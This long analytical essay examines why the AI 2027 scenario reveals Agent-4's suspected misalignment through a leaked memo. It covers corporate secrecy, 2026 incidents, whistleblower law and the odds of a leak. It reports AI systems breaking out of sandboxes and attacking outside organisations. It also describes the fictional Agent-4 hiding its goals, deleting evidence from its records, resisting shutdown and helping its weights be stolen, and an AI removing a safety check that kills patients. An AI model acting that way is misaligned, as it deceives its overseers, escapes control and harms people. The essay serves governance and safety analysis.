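The Oversight Committee continues after the argument about Agent-4 ends. In the Slowdown ending, the President uses emergency powers to merge OpenBrain's leading American rivals into it, and the committee grows to ten to twenty people, about half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the President. It controls all changes to the Spec. By early 2028 it also controls Safer-3, the third of the AIs OpenBrain builds to replace Agent-4.

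In March 2028, with an election coming, the committee's members have to decide who may use Safer-3, which could be the best campaign adviser in the world. They don't all support the same candidate, and an earlier agreement lets every member see the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask which policies people want. The committee gives both major parties the same access. The AI Futures Project puts this down to idealism among some members and "the implicit threat of whistleblowing", because Congress, the courts and the public would react badly to news that a committee was choosing the next president.

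Nobody leaks anything this time, but the committee members only need to believe that somebody might, and the October 2027 leak gives them good reason to. The same threat matters more in a note at the end of the scenario. If some members plotted to end democracy, others could go to the press or to Congress, which would probably demand control of the AIs for itself. This depends on the committee being divided, because Congress could do little against AIs that already ran the government, industry and the army and all worked for one side.

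The possibility of a leak also affects OpenBrain before October. Kokotajlo told Patel that a company in OpenBrain's position could probably keep the President from learning how far its AIs had advanced, but it would be taking a large risk, because he might find out anyway, perhaps from a whistleblower, and nationalise the company in anger. So early in 2027 OpenBrain decides to alert the President with frightening demonstrations and ask for his help in going faster. The fear of a leak makes the company more open with the President, but not with Congress or the public.

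### Could the plot do without it?

When Patel asked about the turning point of the story, Kokotajlo described it without mentioning the leak, the newspaper, Congress or the committee. In his account, the company automates its research, finds worrying but inconclusive evidence that its AIs are misaligned, and then has a choice. In one version it takes the evidence seriously, goes back to an earlier model and builds up again from there. In the other it applies a shallow patch and proceeds. The AI Futures Project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarizes the Slowdown ending in a similar way, with OpenBrain learning that Agent-4 is misaligned and shutting it down.

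These are short summaries, and Kokotajlo was speaking from memory. He placed the crisis in August, while the published text has the warning signs in September and the vote in October. Later in the same interview, Alexander called the whistleblower "a big part of our scenario". Still, the omission shows that the authors can describe the central choice as a company's decision about its own evidence.

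The Oversight Committee might exist even without the leak. Kokotajlo explained it to Patel as a deal between two sides that could hurt each other. The White House can threaten to take control of the company under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President emergency powers over private industry. The chief executive can threaten to fight in the courts and in public. After some posturing, both prefer a contract that settles who makes which decisions. The deal requires a powerful company and a nervous President, and the story has both by August 2027. Without the article, though, the two sides could make the deal later and in private, and a committee set up to share power might never ask the alignment team for a briefing.

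The United States could also lose secrets to China through the leak. China lost its last spy in OpenBrain in August 2027, yet by January 2028, in the Slowdown ending, DeepCent knows about America's experience with Agent-4 and suspects that its own AI is similarly misaligned. AI 2027 does not say how DeepCent found out, but the New York Times story would be an obvious route.

The Race ending would barely change without the leak. OpenBrain's leaders had already decided not to pause, Agent-4 would have gone on building its successor, and the quick fixes could have followed from the September meetings. The Slowdown ending would change much more, because the same executives would have to reverse their own decision within weeks, in private, with no new information and DeepCent as close behind as before.

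## Why did the authors choose a leak rather than an announcement by the company?

AI 2027 doesn't give a reason. In September, OpenBrain's safety team asks the leadership to shelve Agent-4. The leadership declines, and nobody in the chapter suggests telling the public. The memo leaks to the New York Times in October.

The best guide to the authors' thinking is an essay Kokotajlo published in April 2025, the same month as the scenario. The essay is about real companies and does not discuss the leak, so applying its argument to OpenBrain is an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because Kokotajlo refers readers to both endings of AI 2027 for illustrations of what he has in mind.

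### Why secrecy is the default

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo defines AGI as an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. He expects the company that builds one to hide it for months while using it to automate research and build stronger systems. He thinks its leaders will fear that an announcement would cause a public backlash and general chaos and make their competitors race harder. Privately, they may also fear being shut down or slowed down. They will also want to keep their enemies at home and abroad from finding out.

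Kokotajlo guessed that a company already waited three to nine months before announcing a new capability. OpenBrain roughly fits this pattern. It has Agent-3 in March 2027 and sells a weaker version in July, and it never releases Agent-2. Because of the leak, the public hears about Agent-4 after only about a month, much sooner than it would have on OpenBrain's usual schedule.

His historical comparison is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid the atomic bomb from Congress, partly because they feared it would cut off their funding. Stalin still knew more about the project than Congress did. Something similar happens in AI 2027. China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before it loses its last spy in August, so in September the Chinese leadership knows that Agent-4 is coming and the American public doesn't.

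Kokotajlo worries mainly about who would make the decisions under these conditions. A few dozen people would have to find out whether the newest AI could be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. He compares this to the physicists who worried that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, did the calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts, because each of them might leak. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

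At OpenBrain's September meetings, the leaders who judge the memo have the most to lose if it is right, and nobody outside the silo can check their judgment. If the authors believed that real leaders would behave this way, they would have found it hard to write a company announcement into the story at this point.

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would make things worse, because announcing a milestone would intensify the race and the winner would be somebody who cut corners on safety. He changed his mind because he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if Americans don't. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the theft of a leading American model was quite plausible, since such industrial espionage happens all the time. He had also hoped that good people would reach AGI first,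 but he now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse that much power.

In April 2025 he proposed a compromise. The public would know what the newest systems can do, and scientists could study them, but nobody outside the company would get the weights. A company would publish the test scores of its best internal systems and give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it was still using. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and let its employees criticise the document online without asking permission.

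Under those rules, nobody would have needed to leak the memo. OpenBrain would have had to explain publicly why it trusted Agent-4, its alignment researchers could have posted their objections, and thousands of other people could have repeated the noise tests. Kokotajlo says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in any particular set of policies. He also allows that secrecy might prove impossible, for example if building AGI required training it on millions of customer conversations.

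One reader replied under *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that going public wouldn't spread power, because whoever chooses the AI's goals ends up with the power. The reader argued that if the developers told the President, the government would take over, and if they told everyone and tried to set up a democratic process, the government would capture it. Even if it didn't, the results would be close to random, because nobody has a reliable way of combining the wishes of a whole population. This is a serious objection to the idea that openness prevents a power grab. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that matters for the memo, that openness helps people notice misalignment, because that depends only on more people looking at the evidence.

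### Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI and his proposals with Dean Ball

The essay had been in Kokotajlo's drafts for a year, so he began it at about the time he left OpenAI. He resigned in the spring of 2024, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused the exit terms, at the risk of losing his shares. They required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. After the news site Vox described the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise.

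The secret was much smaller than Agent-4, but events happened in the same order as in the story. A company keeps something quiet, an insider is willing to lose something by talking, journalists report the secret, and the company quickly changes course. This probably influenced the plot, but it can't be the whole explanation, since AI 2027 has four other authors.

A few months later Kokotajlo wrote an opinion piece for Time magazine with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is usually much warier of AI regulation than he is. AI 2027 links to it for readers who want a taste of its authors' policy views. Ball and Kokotajlo make four proposals:

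- A company should tell the public when it first sees a major new capability in one of its systems, including systems it hasn't released.
- It should publish the goals and rules that it trains its AIs to follow.
- It should publish its safety case and its view of the possible risks.
- The law should protect employees who report dangers.

The October article in the story reveals that Agent-4 exists and is extremely capable, and that some OpenBrain researchers think it is working against them. The rule on capabilities would have made Agent-4's existence and abilities public by September. It probably wouldn't have made the researchers' suspicions public, because it covers what an AI can do and the memo is about what Agent-4 wants. The safety case comes closer, since OpenBrain would have had to explain away the noise tests and the probes in writing, but a company could still leave out whatever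 looked bad. Presumably this is part of the reason for the fourth proposal, which makes sense only if some companies will break or bend the other three.

### What OpenBrain would gain or lose by announcing

Secrecy isn't obviously irrational for OpenBrain, even if it is bad for everyone else. If the chief executive had published the memo in September, he could hardly have told the country that an AI might be plotting against its makers and then kept using it. Publishing would in practice have meant accepting the pause that he and his colleagues had just refused. Their reasons for refusing were respectable. The evidence was circumstantial, so they might have caused a panic over a quirk in the measurements, and DeepCent was two months behind.

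They also have less respectable reasons. In July OpenBrain's American rivals were already asking for regulation to slow it down, and the memo would give them a strong argument. OpenBrain also stands to gain from the President's goodwill. In August the White House drew up contingency plans to take the rivals' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain would put that goodwill at risk if it admitted that its newest system might be hostile, about a month after telling the President that its systems were fully obedient.

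On the other hand, an announcement would bring in outside researchers, which eventually leads to the proof in the Slowdown ending. It might also open the way to a treaty with China. In August, American diplomats had considered whether the two countries could halt research if someone found evidence of AIs going rogue. The memo is such evidence, and China has an interest in a halt. But most of these benefits would go to the rest of the world rather than to OpenBrain, which would bear the disadvantages.

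By Kokotajlo's own reasoning, a public announcement would give DeepCent very little if it is already racing as hard as it can and already knows the plans for Agent-4. OpenBrain would still lose its lead if it paused, but not from publicity alone. That leaves the fear of being slowed down at home as the strongest motive for silence, which Kokotajlo thinks leaders will keep to themselves.

Leaders who keep quiet are betting that nobody will expose them. Suppose an announcement would do one unit of damage and exposure would do two, because a cover-up looks worse than a confession. Silence then does less expected damage as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. If there is a 20% chance of a leak each month, the chance over two months is 36%, and it passes 50% a little after three months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why fast AI progress makes secrecy more attractive.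 In the Race ending, Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November, so the leaders need to keep the secret for only about two months. At September's pace, those two months bring as much algorithmic progress as humans alone would make in about eight years.

AI 2027 may make the case for silence even stronger than this, because exposure does OpenBrain surprisingly little harm. The chief executive keeps his job, and the government adds a committee to an existing contract. In the Race ending the company then continues at almost full speed, and in the Slowdown ending it loses Agent-4 but later absorbs its main American rivals. If a leak harms a company no more than an announcement would, silence is the better bet even when a leak is certain. Kokotajlo's essay adds that a President who already knows the secret would probably treat a leaker as a traitor, which is another reason to expect little harm to the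 company.

Silence stops being in the company's interest when one of these conditions changes. Most obviously, if an outsider already had the evidence, the company could only choose whether to speak first. Slower progress would also change the calculation, since a secret is much harder to keep for two years than for two months. Proof that Agent-4 was hostile would change it too, because OpenBrain's leaders would want to shut it down for their own sake, and catching and stopping a dangerous AI would be fairly creditable to announce. In September, though, only people in the silo know about the memo, progress is extremely fast, and nobody has proof.

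A law could also change the company's decision. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two (Fortune, 2026). Odd test results like those in the memo would probably not count, because nobody has been harmed yet. Reports also go to the regulator, not the public. After OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, the European Commission confirmed to journalists that OpenAI had sent a report but wouldn't say when.

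### Who told the public in 2026

Events in 2026 offer a rough test of whether real companies behave like OpenBrain. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke out of their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face suspected an AI partly because the attack was so fast. Kokotajlo recalled in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded at the end of that month, that the company was also puzzled because the intruder went after its cybersecurity datasets and didn't try to steal money. He called the attack a more egregious example of misalignment than anything in the 2026 chapters of AI 2027.

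Three other cases followed. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured security tests, some as far back as April. OpenAI's agents also gained access to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

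| Case | Who told the public first | How late | Pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Three days after the attack ended. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days after that | The victim had already gone public |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | Anthropic | More than three months after the earliest | The Hugging Face attack had been public for two weeks |
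| Access to Medicare | OpenAI | It learned of this in August and reported it in September | Members of Congress had been asking about similar cases |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's test results | The Wall Street Journal | Before the planned release | No victim and no known incident |

A critic of AI 2027 could fairly say that companies are more open than its authors assumed. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack by its own agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation that described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. In the story, OpenBrain does nothing comparable. Anthropic's case is probably the best evidence, because the company disclosed its own models' break-ins before anyone else did. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Hugging Face scandal prompted the disclosure.

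The usual reply is that most of these cases had victims outside the company. Hugging Face could go public whatever OpenAI decided, and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into could have discovered the break-ins and done the same. By the reasoning above, silence was already a bad choice for both companies. In OpenBrain's case, Agent-4 has not attacked anyone, and the only people who know that something may be wrong work for OpenBrain or the government.

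Members of Congress also tested how much OpenAI would disclose voluntarily. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask the company directly whether it knew of any similar incidents that the public didn't know about. Ryan said that it refused to answer, according to Fortune. Ryan is a critic of the company, and OpenAI may have had legal reasons for refusing.

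GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest match to the story. Of the four cases, it is the only one with no outside victim and the only one where the evidence concerned an unreleased model's behavior in internal tests. The public learned about it from a newspaper. But OpenAI had already decided not to release the model, whereas OpenBrain kept Agent-4 running. It is also unclear whether the newspaper's information came from a whistleblower, an ordinary source or the company itself. One case can't establish a pattern, but this one fits the authors' guess about who would tell the public first.

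Kokotajlo said in July 2026 that governance was going better than he had expected and alignment somewhat worse, the reverse of his view a year or two earlier. He was optimistic about governance because the Trump administration seemed more willing to confront the companies, and because the public and some members of Congress were taking the risks more seriously. He didn't mention the companies becoming more open.

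The events of 2026 probably show that a company will admit to a break-in, sometimes before it has to. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would publish a memo like the one in the story, which reports suspicions about the motives of an AI that outsiders don't know exists. Companies in 2026 also have a different relationship with the public, because they make money by selling access to models close to their best. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's best system is worth more to it as a researcher than as a product, and the company can hide it without losing customers.

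### How the later scenarios bring misalignment to light

The AI Futures Project kept the leak when it next told this story, in the 2026 scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. The scenario makes two main changes: OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. A whistleblower still gives the memo to the New York Times, on 10 October 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped shape the scenario, but its writer worked on it during a training programme for AI safety researchers and deliberately kept much of the original. The repeated leak is therefore fairly weak evidence that the team reconsidered the choice.

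In the spring of 2027, a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's AI, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medicine. To make the software faster, the AI removes a rarely used safety check, and four patients in intensive care die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the records that the AI knew about the danger and went ahead without telling the engineers. The company takes Neuro-2 off the market immediately. Congress passes a law requiring companies to hand over their most advanced models for national security testing, and funds $1.5 billion of research on understanding and controlling AI.

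In the story, misalignment comes to light in two ways. If an AI in public use kills people, the news spreads whether or not the company wants it to, but someone has to leak the evidence when an AI in a silo only looks suspicious. Real companies had not yet faced anything like the Hugging Face attack when the scenario came out at the start of 2026. So far, this division looks about right.

This version also gives a reason to worry when a company spends weeks arguing over a memo in private. Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may catch it and has contingency plans. At the end of September, once the memo is circulating, it starts to carry them out. Since it handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, it lets the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed, and DeepCent has a copy by the time the Times prints the story. An immediate announcement wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because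 Agent-4 would have read it too. But the delay gives Agent-4 time to act while the public and most of the government don't know there is anything to watch.

The leak doesn't settle the matter either. Some people dismiss the memo as science fiction, and the President orders Elaris's AI and Agent-4 to test each other under the supervision of the Department of Energy. Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its records, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. The government publishes a redacted report and gives the full one to the White House and selected committees of Congress. The President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 because it was found more likely than not to be misaligned. The announcement finally comes from the government, after a week of testing prompted by the leak.

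The clearest sign of why AI 2027 has a leak is probably its contrast with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the same team published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project introduced *Plan A* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. It requires companies to work in the open. In AI 2027, which describes what the team thinks will happen, companies hide their most advanced systems and the public depends on a whistleblower.

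In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. One condition of the deal is what Kokotajlo calls total research transparency. Datacentres that serve customers would operate much as they do now and keep customers' conversations private. Datacentres that train new AIs would publish records of everything they do, so that anyone could see a new model's design and how the company trained and aligned it. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could see what it was allowing and complain. In Axios's *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Kokotajlo described the idea as openness about "everything but the model weights".

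Under total research transparency, a company couldn't keep strange test results to itself as OpenBrain does in September, because outside scientists would see them at about the same time as its own staff. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a member of METR's staff calls the idea a very tall order, since the most powerful companies in the world would have to give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States would have to give up a large part of its lead over China. The writer expects something more limited, in which outside auditors inspect the companies and report what they find. With such auditors, OpenBrain's researchers could at least have shown the memo to someone other than their bosses.

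Some people who worry about AI as much as Kokotajlo does think openness makes it more dangerous. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that AI advances mainly through published research, and that a published discovery might one day let people build a superhuman AI on modest hardware that no treaty about datacentres would cover. The reader would prefer to make spreading such knowledge a crime, as governments already do with parts of nuclear weapons research. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if the political will appeared, but he objected that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the companies' safety cases.

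Even full openness might not expose an AI like Agent-4. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A would most likely fail because regulators approved a dangerous AI they believed was safe. A clever misaligned AI may understand its situation and hide its goals until it no longer needs to, and publishing its training records wouldn't necessarily reveal them. He thinks this mistake is most likely in the first years of the agreement, before scientists and regulators have had much practice. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. In the meantime, Kokotajlo would like the American government to take smaller steps that don't require a treaty, such as protecting whistleblowers.

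## Would someone inside leak the memo?

A single insider could give the memo to the New York Times, so the chance of a leak depends on how many people have a copy, how hard it is to get one out, and what a leaker would expect to happen afterwards.

### Who could have a copy

The alignment researchers circulate the memo inside the company, but the story doesn't specify who receives it. The closest thing to a list is a footnote in which the AI Futures Project breaks down the silo as of January 2027. The company's side has the capabilities staff, ten alignment researchers, ten executives, 25 people in security, monitoring and control, and 15 on teams that test for dangerous capabilities. The government's side has 50 officials, including 15 from the White House and only five from the US AI Safety Institute.

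The ten alignment researchers certainly have the memo, and the executives who argued with them about it presumably do too. The security and monitoring staff have good reason to read it, because the AI suspected of misalignment guards their network. That makes perhaps 60 people at OpenBrain, not counting any curious capabilities researchers. It is unclear whether any officials had seen it.

The test results that the newspaper cites alongside the memo's red flags are a small clue to the leaker's identity. The 15 people testing for dangerous capabilities would have produced results of that sort, so the leaker may well be one of them rather than someone who wrote the memo. But an executive could also have had everything the newspaper printed.

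### What stands in the way

OpenBrain's purge of AI safety sympathisers in May, its security clearances and the government's wiretaps all make this kind of leak harder.

OpenBrain couldn't purge everyone who worries about alignment, because its alignment team needs some of them, and the memo shows that some are still there. Firing sympathisers elsewhere in the company probably removed more people who might have read the memo than people who might have written it.

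The network is a more serious obstacle. Copies of Agent-4 watch it for suspicious traffic and constantly attack it to find weak points, which other copies repair. An employee who tried to upload the memo to a newspaper would have to get it past the AI accused in the memo. Agent-4 could stop the upload without misbehaving, because its job includes reporting employees who send confidential files to outsiders.

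At first sight, then, the story has a hole in it, because a whistleblower gets the memo out anyway.

### How it could get out anyway

The best reply is that someone could leak the memo without using the network. It is a short argument, so a person can print it, photograph a screen or remember it. AI 2027 makes a similar point in its May chapter, where OpenBrain has secured its models' weights but still struggles to protect secrets that are "simple enough to relay verbally". OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. One of them could take about five minutes over dinner to explain why the researchers distrust Agent-4, and the listener might be a former colleague who lost their job in May and knows how to reach a reporter.

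In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at the National Security Agency, printed a classified report on Russian hacking, carried it out of the building and mailed it to a news site. The agency had better security than the company in the story, but its network defences did not stop her from taking out a paper copy.

The story also shows that OpenBrain's screening doesn't catch everyone. One spy survives the May clearances and keeps passing secrets to Beijing until the wiretaps expose him in August. He has to make contact repeatedly, whereas a whistleblower needs to make contact only once, so the leak is consistent with the rest of the plot.

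But Winner was caught quickly. According to the FBI's affidavit, only six people had printed the report, and she was the only one of them whose work computer showed emails to the news site. The FBI arrested her two days before the site published the story, and a court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison. OpenBrain would have a few dozen suspects, recordings of their calls and an AI that could read every log in an afternoon. Its barriers can't stop someone from taking the memo out, so they work mostly by making potential leakers expect to be caught.

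Agent-4 might try to prevent a leak as well as investigate afterwards. It could work out from staff messages who was likely to talk and warn their managers. But if it accused an alignment researcher just after the alignment researchers had accused it, the managers might see this as further evidence against Agent-4. An AI trying to look loyal could reasonably decide it was safer to stay out of the argument.

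### Why someone would take the risk

The people who wrote the memo have just lost the internal argument, so they can't expect much from raising it again internally. They also believe there is a serious chance that AI will take over, possibly within months, and someone who really believes this may not be very frightened of prison.

Real researchers do talk this way. *Gambling with our lives* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a researcher who had just quit Anthropic said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed.

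There are also decent reasons to keep quiet. If one of the silo's ten alignment researchers leaks the memo and loses their clearance, the group that can still test Agent-4 shrinks by a tenth, and the investigation that follows may remove several more. The evidence is circumstantial, so a careful researcher may want to wait for stronger evidence. The leak might also help DeepCent or lead the government to replace the company's managers with people who care even less about alignment. I think the most likely leaker is someone who agrees with the memo but doesn't think their own daily work can fix the problem, which is another reason to think the memo's writers are less likely to leak it.

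### The chance that at least one person leaks

Suppose that N people decide independently whether to leak the memo, and each has the same chance p of leaking it in the two months before Agent-4 finishes its successor. The chance that they all stay quiet is (1 - p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 - (1 - p)^N.

| Chance that each person leaks | 10 people have the memo | 50 people have the memo |
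|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99% |

If fifty people read the memo, a leak is more likely than not even if each has a 98% chance of keeping it secret. This is the usual argument that widely shared secrets get out, and it makes the story's leak seem likely.

The formula assumes that the people are independent, but OpenBrain's staff are not. They all passed the same screening, which removed the people most likely to talk. They also face the same wiretaps and laws, and the same lawyers tell them what those laws mean. If one is too frightened to act, the others probably are too.

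To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose there is an 80% chance that the security measures have frightened everyone, so that each person has only a 1% chance of leaking. There is a 20% chance that the measures have mostly made people angry, and then each person has a 21% chance. The average is 5% per person. If each person independently had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one leak would be 40% with ten people and 92% with fifty. With the two possibilities above, it is 26% with ten people and 52% with fifty. If the measures have frightened everyone, it is only about 10% with ten people and 39% with fifty.

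People are also less willing to leak the memo when few others have it. If ten people have it, each knows that investigators will start with a list of ten names. A leader who wanted to prevent a leak would therefore keep the list short, which lowers both N and p. OpenBrain's researchers raise both when they circulate the memo, whether or not they intend to give a leaker cover.

### What the law protects

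In December 2026, no American law clearly protects an employee of an AI company who gives a document like the memo to a newspaper.

California comes closest to having a law written for this situation. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to the state's labour code. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. According to Booth's *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (2025), a risk counts as catastrophic if it endangers 50 lives or threatens a billion dollars of damage.

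The protection covers staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. That would include the alignment team, but not an ordinary engineer who came across the memo. Protection also depends on who receives the report. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and the company's own compliance officers, but not newspapers.

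Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. This would have done little for the people who wrote the memo, because their executives already knew their views. Monthly updates are also very slow when the AIs make a year's algorithmic progress in a week.

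A different part of the Act fits the memo well. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenBrain would reply that it had only suspicions. But an alignment researcher who thought the company should have reported the incident could send the Attorney General a complaint with the memo attached, and the law would protect them.

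Reporting the memo to California's Attorney General might work better than it sounds, because the office has shown that it will take on a leading developer. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit centres on an attack on Hugging Face four months earlier. In the story, a suit four months after the memo would come in January 2028, too late to matter.

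The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and that part has applied since August 2026. Of these laws, only the directive ever protects AI company staff who go to the press. They may do so after reporting to the authorities without getting a proper response. They may also go straight to the press if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would probably do nothing. The people who wrote the memo could make a good argument under either condition. But they work in San Francisco for a company that hasn't released its best models in Europe, so it is doubtful that the Act applies to Agent-4 at all.

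Six senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, workers could warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those fired for it could get their jobs back with double the lost pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026 and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

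The bill has a fair amount of outside support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* described a letter from 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, and said that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage disclosures. But even this bill wouldn't cover the leak in the story.

| Law | Who can use it | Where they can take a concern | Does it cover a newspaper? |
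|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for serious safety risks | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators | No |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Workers reporting breaches of EU law | The company, public authorities, sometimes the public | Under strict conditions |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI workers | Congress, the Justice Department, the employer | No |
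| Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | Most federal civil servants | Almost anyone, if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release | Often |

The last row is odd because a government official in OpenBrain's silo could be safer talking to the Times than the researchers who wrote the memo. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut marshals from overnight flights, because only a regulation, not a statute, prohibited the disclosure. The official might still violate a statute against revealing companies' trade secrets, and the protection MacLean relied on doesn't cover employees of the intelligence agencies.

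If the memo were classified, everyone in the silo would be in a different legal position. OpenBrain's staff hold clearances, but this doesn't make everything they write secret. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls or that someone produces for it, and not merely to avoid embarrassment. A private company's worries about its own AI may fall outside those limits. But OpenBrain works under a defence contract, and officials could argue that its most advanced system is a military matter.

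If the memo were classified, the exception for civil servants would disappear. A leaker could face charges under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison per count, and American courts have not accepted the defence that publication served the public. The lawful options would narrow to recipients such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Going to Congress would still take the information outside the silo, which has no one from Congress in it, but would not put it in the news.

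Even if the memo is not classified, the leaker could lose their job and shares and be sued over trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not people who reveal one to a reporter.

A few organisations help people in this position. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets employees ask outside experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The Signals Network and Whistleblower Aid offer legal and practical support. An OpenBrain researcher would have to contact them without using a phone the government might be tapping.

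### What insiders have done so far

Several safety researchers have given up jobs and money to warn the public since 2024. In June of that year, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. *A Right to Warn* asks companies to set up anonymous channels to their boards, to regulators and to an independent body, and not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. That last request comes very close to describing the leak in AI 2027, which appeared ten months later with Kokotajlo as lead author.

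Two months before that letter, OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported. Aschenbrenner disputes this, saying he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He later told Patel that OpenAI had already given him a warning after he sent board members a memo about the company's weak security. OpenAI denied firing him over his security concerns.

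In July 2026, employees of the major developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that went viral. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the industry soon afterwards. Robinson admitted in his resignation essay, which thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that quitting OpenAI to sound the alarm had become something of a cliché.

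These people made real sacrifices, so it is hard to argue that nobody at OpenBrain would. But Coxon objected to the race to build self-improving AI, and Robinson to a careless culture. Neither based his case on secret test results about one particular model. A public resignation is legal, brings sympathy, and doesn't require breaking promises of confidentiality, as the leak in the story does.

OpenAI's most recent firings show what happens to employees who are only suspected of leaking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, begins with a 1 September 2026 article in The Information, which claimed that the new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security team called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak,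 Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, to disappear. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the newspaper's source. Korbak had been OpenAI's contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) described a letter in which the three wrote that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement at the company. Korbak said former colleagues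 were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

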